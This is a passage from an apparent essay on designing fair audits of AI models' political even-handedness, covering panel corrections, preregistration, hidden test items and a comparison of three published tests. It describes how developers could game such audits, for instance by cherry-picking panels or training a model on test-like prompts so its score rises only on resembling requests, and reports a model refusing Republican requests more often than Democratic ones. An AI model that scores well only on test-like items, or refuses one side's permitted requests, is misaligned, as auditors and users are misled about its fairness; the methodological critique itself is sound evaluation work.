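The corrected interval is wider than the original but lies entirely within the margin, so the model passes. This calculation treats the two sources of error as independent. If the panel and the model worked on the same 200 pairs, a better method is to subtract the panel's difference from the model's gap for each topic and calculate the interval from the 200 results.

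### How the correction could be abused

In this example the correction turns a fail into a pass, which gives the developer a strong reason to want one. It wouldn't need as much as 0.15. Any estimate above about 0.07 would bring the upper end of the interval under 0.30. If the items were in fact perfectly matched, a panel with a standard error of 0.06 would still produce an estimate that high about 12% of the time. A company that ran five panels and published the most convenient one would have a 47% chance of getting the correction it needed:

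1 − 0.88⁵ = 0.47.

A developer could also cheat by choosing the panellists, because the panel's average is correct only if its two halves are equally biased. If the developer recruited committed liberals and lukewarm conservatives, and the liberals were more biased by 0.30, the panel would produce the whole 0.15 even if the items were perfectly matched.

The two groups' separate ratings provide some protection. Here are two invented panels with the same average:

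| | Liberals: left-side answers better by | Conservatives: left-side answers better by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Panel B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

On Panel A, only the liberals think the left-side reference answers are better, so their partisanship could explain the whole correction. On Panel B, the conservatives think so too, against their own side's interest. A cautious auditor would subtract only the difference that conservatives also see, which is zero for Panel A and 0.10 for Panel B. As long as the conservatives aren't biased against their own side, the true item difference should be at least that large, apart from sampling error.

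The model fails with Panel A, as before. With Panel B, the corrected gap is 0.10. Half a panel gives a less precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.085, so the combined standard error is 0.12. The interval runs from −0.10 to just under 0.30, so the model narrowly passes. If the panel had found the right-side answers better, the audit would use the liberals' concession instead.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be when both groups are honest but partisan, and it will sometimes fail a fair model. That seems acceptable because the developer can avoid such failures by writing better-matched items. The auditor should also commit to a single panel, let each side recruit its own half, apply the correction regardless of which side it favors, and publish the result with and without the correction.

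### Agreeing on the rules in advance

Most of these safeguards work only if the auditor can't change them after seeing the results. Preregistration means publishing a dated plan that fixes the items, exclusions, analysis and margin before any data come in. Even a careful audit involves judgment calls. When Anthropic compared its Claude graders with GPT-5, it lowered the threshold at which Claude counted an answer as acknowledging opposing views from 0.5 to 0.1. It had a good reason, because GPT-5's probabilities weren't available and the two graders needed a common standard. But an auditor who chose a threshold after seeing which model benefited would deserve less trust, and readers need a preregistered plan to tell the two cases apart.

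Preregistration has helped test a disputed claim about left and right in political psychology. An influential 2008 study of 46 people in Nebraska linked conservative views to stronger physical reactions to threatening images and sudden noises. Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020), in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, repeated the study with 202 people and a plan registered in advance. Neither this replication nor two looser ones, in the United States and the Netherlands, supported the original conclusion. Because the plan was public, nobody could say that the team had tried several analyses and kept the one that suited it.

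A plan can still be unfair if only one side writes it. In an adversarial collaboration, a practice championed by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count as evidence for each view. *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to test critics' argument that a mostly liberal field would produce less reliable findings when those findings suited liberals. People from across the political spectrum rated the slant of the abstracts of 194 articles whose results others had tried to replicate. Liberal-slanted findings replicated about as often as conservative-slanted ones, whatever the raters' own politics. The study also found modest evidence that strongly slanted research of either kind replicated less often.

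In the dispute over the 51 pooled experiments, Ditto's group and its critics exchanged papers, each side defending its own idea of which topics count. In an adversarial collaboration, only the participants, not the whole field, have to agree on the topics, and they have to do so before they know which side the choice will help.

For an AI audit, a liberal and a conservative organisation could each nominate half of the topics and half of the panel, and each would get a few vetoes. Together they would choose the graders, the margin and the wording of the conclusion for each possible result. If they couldn't agree on a margin, the audit could report a verdict under each side's proposal. The main drawback is that negotiations could take months. Anthropic replaced every model in its original comparison within a year of publishing its test, so the two organisations should negotiate a template once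 and reuse it for each new model. The organisations may also not represent their sides well, since a think tank that agrees to take part may be more moderate than the public figures who will later attack the result.

### Hidden items and open settings

A public test lets outsiders repeat a company's results, but it also lets developers train their models on the questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes an evaluation that still uses the 1,350 public pairs. Scores on these pairs could rise because models have become fairer or because they have been trained on this kind of question.

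Harris and colleagues inadvertently showed how easy it would be to train a model for Anthropic's even-handedness test. They used the test's 60 categories and nine task types to generate 3,240 new pairs of prompts, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on answers with a deliberate progressive or conservative slant. On Anthropic's pairs, the original model scored 82%, and versions trained on the slanted answers scored about 50%. The score was 65% when each training prompt included a truthful label of its answer's slant and the test prompts included a request for unbiased answers. The experiment was about training with flawed feedback, and it lowered the score. A developer could raise the score by using the same method with balanced answers, without copying any test questions, but the experiment is not evidence that any developer has done so.

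Training a model to be even-handed is good, but the model may become even-handed only on requests that resemble the test. An auditor can check for this by writing a large pool of test pairs, publishing a random part of it and keeping the rest hidden. Suppose a model fails 1% of 1,350 public pairs and 5% of 400 hidden ones. If the pairs are independent, the difference is more than three times its standard error, and because the split was random, the hidden pairs shouldn't be harder.

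Hidden items have two drawbacks. Developers can see the prompts once the auditor sends them to a model on the company's servers, so the auditor has to retire them after use and pay for new ones. Critics also can't inspect the items while they are hidden. Representatives of both sides could examine them under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could publish them after they retire. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, would let readers confirm that nobody had altered the items in the meantime.

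The test settings, by contrast, should be completely open. An audit should state the exact model version, the date, the full system prompt, whether the model could search the web, and how long it could reason before answering, because these details change results. In 2025 Anthropic found that letting its models reason at length made no significant difference to their even-handedness, but in the system card for Sonnet 5, all three models compared were more even-handed when allowed to do so. OpenAI's test leaves out web search, but Anthropic's April 2026 check found that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. An audit without search may therefore test a version of the product that voters rarely use.

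Auditors must also disclose changes to the test. Anthropic made a small change to how it graded unusually formatted answers, which slightly altered the scores of its earlier models. It reran some of those models and was right to exclude Fable 5, which it hadn't rerun, because the comparison would otherwise have mixed scores from two versions of the test.

Publishing all this takes little effort, though some companies treat their system prompts as confidential. Even with full disclosure, a good result for Anthropic's app doesn't extend to products that other businesses build on Claude, because those businesses can configure it to reflect their own values.

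### How three existing tests compare

The table sets three published tests against these standards. "No" includes practices that the published account doesn't mention.

| Standard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Törnberg and Schimmel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the kind of bias | Yes: unequal help | Yes: five faults | Yes: position and adaptation to the asker |
| Defines the item population | Partly: US political topics | Partly: party platforms and cultural issues | Yes: three published questionnaires |
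| Balanced and representative results | Balanced only | Partly: adds a sample of real traffic | No |
| Three forms of item | Mainly mirrored | Natural only | No: survey questions |
| Mixed panel rates the item difference | No | No | No |
| Separate truth classes | No | No | No |
| Varies the asker | No | Partly: through the slant of the prompt | Yes |
| Controls and rewordings | No | Partly: neutral questions | Partly: non-political askers and repeated runs |
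| Signed and unsigned gaps | Unsigned only | Partly: scores by slant | Signed only |
| Refusals by side | No | No | No |
| Several graders and people from both sides | Partly: graders from two companies | No: one grader | Not needed: fixed answer options |
| Equivalence test with a fixed margin | No | No | No |
| Preregistered with opponents | No | No | No |
| Hidden items | No | Partly: unpublished, but the developer has them | No |
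| Model version and system prompt | Yes | Partly: names the models | Yes |

Some of these standards go beyond what Törnberg and Schimmel's study needed, because it was meant to test an idea about audits rather than certify a model. The companies could meet others almost immediately. Anthropic could publish a signed gap and refusals by side, and OpenAI could break down its scores by each combination of slant and fault. The panel and the agreement with opponents would take considerable money and time, but sceptical outsiders have the most reason to ask for them.

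### Objections

Some critics will say the whole project is mistaken because neutrality is impossible. A prompt about immigration has to call people "illegal", "undocumented" or something else, and each term favors somebody. Treating the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans as fair is also a political judgement, and it leaves out everyone whose views don't fit between the two. An audit that balanced the main American positions in the 1850s, for example, would have treated slavery as a question of values on which a model should help both sides equally.

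An auditor should admit that much of this is true. Equal treatment isn't always right, and deciding which questions deserve it is a moral judgment that can't be made with statistics. The audit should therefore publish how it classified each item, so that people can object to particular classifications. But some models can be more even-handed than others even if none is perfectly neutral. The Stochastic Parrot found that GPT-6 Luna declines the Republican version of an email request far more often than the Democratic one, and we can call that unequal without a theory of neutrality. Several of the proposed measurements also don't need a neutral starting point. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a neutral prompt is hard even to define, but an auditor can still measure the difference between a model's answers to a liberal and to a conservative.

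A narrower objection is that the choice of margin is political. Whoever sets it decides which models pass, and governments have an interest in the result. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic promoted its political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". A company under such pressure might favour a margin that its own model meets, or one that its competitors' models don't. An administration might tolerate a gap in one direction but not the other.

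Requiring the same margin in both directions solves the last of these problems. For the rest, the auditor can report the smallest margin at which the model would have passed. In the worked audit, this is about 0.34 without the panel's correction and 0.22 with the full correction. The model passes at any margin above this range and fails at any margin below it, so the correction matters only to readers whose own margin falls between the two figures. Choosing a margin is still a political judgment, but readers can make it themselves instead of accepting the auditor's.

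Developers may worry that a symmetry test rewards bland models. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, which is a reasonable aim for questions but a poor one for a persuasive essay. The minimum average score should stop a model from passing by answering every request with the same cautious overview, if the graders mark down answers that don't do what the user asked. GPT-5 sometimes passed such answers when it graded Anthropic's pairs, so the auditor should include some evasive answers among the controls and check that every grader catches them.

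Most academics and campaign groups also cannot afford the full programme, and if only large companies could meet the standard, those companies would be left grading themselves. A small team can still do useful work with little money and no panel by running a label-swap test with three askers, reporting refusals by side and publishing its settings. It should say which standards it skipped and limit its conclusion to what it tested. It could report that a model treated the same policy differently under two party names, but not that the model is fair to both parties.
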